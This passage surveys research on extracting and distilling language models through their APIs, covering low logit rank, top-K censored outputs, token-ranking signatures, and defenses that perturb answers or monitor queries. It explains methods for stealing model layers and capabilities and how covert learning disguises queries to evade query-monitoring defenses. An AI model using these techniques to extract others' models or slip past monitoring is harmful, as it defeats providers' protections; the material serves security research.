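The coefficients come from random continuations, so they contain errors, which repeated rewriting can amplify. If every step doubled the error, 100 steps would multiply it by about 10³⁰. Liu and Moitra therefore correct the estimate at each step by projecting it onto a set of permitted distributions. They measure distance by KL divergence, for which this projection doesn't increase the distance from the true distribution. The copy must solve an optimization problem for every token it generates, but it never queries the original again.

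Random texts alone would not be enough, even at rank 2. Suppose a model outputs 100 fair random bits and then the parity of a secret subset of them, with a 10% chance of error. Only the subset's parity so far affects what comes later, so the rank is 2. Learning the secret subset from random outputs is the noisy parity problem, which has no known efficient algorithm. With conditional queries, the learner can set a single bit to 1 and the others to 0, then look at the final bit. Using 15 queries for each of the 100 positions, the learner can find the whole subset with more than 99% probability.

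### Low logit rank in real models

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. It then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by the total. In nearly all current models, the logits are a linear function of a hidden vector with a few thousand entries or fewer. The lists of logits a learner collects therefore span no more dimensions than that vector has, no matter how many prompts it tries.

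Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this to recover the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to symmetries that don't affect the output. With less than $20 of queries, they also found that the models' hidden vectors had 1,024 and 2,048 entries, respectively. They did not recover the other layers.

In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) ask whether similar structure extends over many tokens. They define matrices with a row for each history and a column for each pair of a continuation and a next token. Each entry is the next token's logit after the history followed by the continuation, minus the average logit over all tokens. A model has logit rank d if every such matrix has rank at most d.

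Low logit rank is provably equivalent to being a simple kind of recurrent network. The network's state is a list of d numbers. Each new token multiplies the state by a matrix that depends on the token and its position, and a linear function of the state gives the next logits. Such a network can represent the noisy parity model above, so low logit rank doesn't make learning from random texts easy either.

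Nobody can compute the full matrix for a real model, so Golowich and colleagues sampled parts of it. For the open model OLMo-7b, the singular values, which measure how much each further dimension contributes, fell roughly as i^(−0.536), and the exponent stayed about the same for larger samples. When the exponent is above 1/2, a fixed rank is enough to reach any given accuracy, however large the matrix, whereas below 1/2 the required rank grows in proportion to the matrix's size. A smaller model, OLMo-1b, had an exponent of about 0.374 before training, so the low-rank structure comes from training and not from the architecture alone.

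An exponent of 0.536 is only just above the threshold, though. If the power law held exactly in an unlimited matrix, a rank of about 9,000 would capture half of the matrix's total squared size, but capturing 90% would take a rank of about 4 × 10¹³. Approximating the model's text may take a lower rank than these figures suggest, because errors in the logits of very unlikely tokens hardly affect the text.

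Golowich and colleagues also used the structure to continue a prompt by combining the model's logits on other prompts, including random strings of tokens. The resulting predictions were closer to the model's own than an earlier training checkpoint's were. Finding the right combination still required queries that included the original prompt, although the researchers expect that a different model could supply the combination.

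*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, proves that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any model whose logit matrices are close enough to rank d. The learner chooses a text and receives all the logits for the next token. As in Liu and Moitra's method, it expresses other histories in terms of a few chosen ones, and it uses linear programming to stop the coefficients from growing as the text gets longer. The low-rank approximation only has to be good on average over texts the model itself would produce. A simplified version of the algorithm, run on a small model of children's stories with rank 4,000, produced readable phrases such as "there was a big house, where a family lived in the house".

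The theorem doesn't yet cover real models. It requires the approximation error to shrink with the rank d like 1/d^C for some large constant C, but on OLMo2-1b the average error shrank like 1/d^0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes about a thousand times the rank. Over the measured ranks, from 5 to 500, the error would fall by only 37%.

### Interfaces that show less

Many APIs return logits or probabilities only for the K most likely tokens. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculate exactly how much information this withholds. Suppose there are ten tokens, and the API returns weights of 6 and 1, before normalization, for the top two. Each of the other eight has a weight between 0 and 1, so their total is between 0 and 8. Their combined probability could therefore be anything from 0 to 8/15,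 or 53%, and no further computation on that one answer can narrow the range.

For a small Qwen3 model with a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, the same calculation with K = 20 gives an average range of 91 percentage points. If the API returns true probabilities instead of unnormalized logits, the learner knows the total probability of the hidden tokens, which averaged 17.6%, but not how it is divided among them.

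Yet hiding most of the distribution didn't protect what the model could do. Nie and colleagues trained the Qwen3 model on grade-school math problems, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then tried to transfer this gain to another copy of the original model:

| What the student learned from | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|
| top-K logits on math prompts | 12% |
| all logits on math prompts | 56% |
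| the teacher's written solutions | 96% |

The student given all the logits closed 99% of the measured gap between its next-token distributions and the teacher's, but recovered little more than half of the skill. This is probably because it matched the teacher on prompts, while the test required it to write solutions. PAC-distillation guarantees a close match only on the distribution the samples are drawn from.

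Written solutions also help a learner because every token is a separate example of how the model continues a text. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) studies a simple model in which each new bit depends on the last d bits through the same logistic formula. The paper proves that a learner can learn this model in polynomial time for every d if it sees the whole generated chain, not just the final output.

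An API can reveal even less by returning only the order of the tokens. The order still carries information about the last layer, because a small hidden vector can't produce every order. If the vector has one entry h, and three tokens have logits h, 2h and 3h, only two of the six orders can occur, one for positive h and one for negative h. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, show that complete rankings are enough to approximately recover the last layer, and that returning only a short list of top tokens prevents this.

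The set of possible rankings also identifies a model, and Finlayson and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to construct another model with the same set. A list can usually be long enough to show this signature but too short to reveal the layer, so a provider could prove which model produced an output without disclosing its parameters.

### Defenses that change the answers or watch the queries

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Providers therefore have a practical reason to ask whether they can prevent extraction without turning away honest customers.

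One defense is to change the answers. A server could give a random wrong answer some of the time, but *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* proves that an attacker can overcome this with only a logarithmic factor more queries. If the errors are independent, for instance, the attacker can repeat each query and take the majority answer, while honest users, who ask once, get the errors. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes a narrower change, perturbing the logits so that an attacker can't estimate their rank. The perturbations have to be small enough to keep the model useful. This defense is aimed at the attack on the last layer, and not at a student that learns from generated text, which doesn't need the rank.

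Another approach is to look for suspicious patterns in the queries without changing the answers. The kink and junta algorithms, for example, send many almost identical inputs, which ordinary customers rarely do. Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, gives a general definition of such defenses. A defense is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it stops every attacker before they can reconstruct the model. If a defense forced all clients to send queries no more useful than random examples, it would protect any model that is hard to learn from random examples.

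Karchmer proves that no efficient defense of this kind can be sound for models computable by small decision trees if it meets even a basic form of completeness. The proof assumes that the noisy parity problem is hard for subexponential-time algorithms.

The attack relies on "covert learning", which Canetti and Karchmer introduced in 2021. If noisy parities are hard to learn, then someone with a secret key can generate strings that look random to every efficient observer but have a hidden structure. An attacker can use this to disguise informative queries as random ones and decode the answers with the key. A defense that accepts random queries from honest users has to accept these too, because it can't distinguish the two. The attacker doesn't need to know how the defense works, and can choose all the queries before seeing any answers.

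The theorem covers small decision trees and defenses that only monitor queries. Limiting the number of queries could still make extraction impractical, since a polynomial number of queries can be very large.
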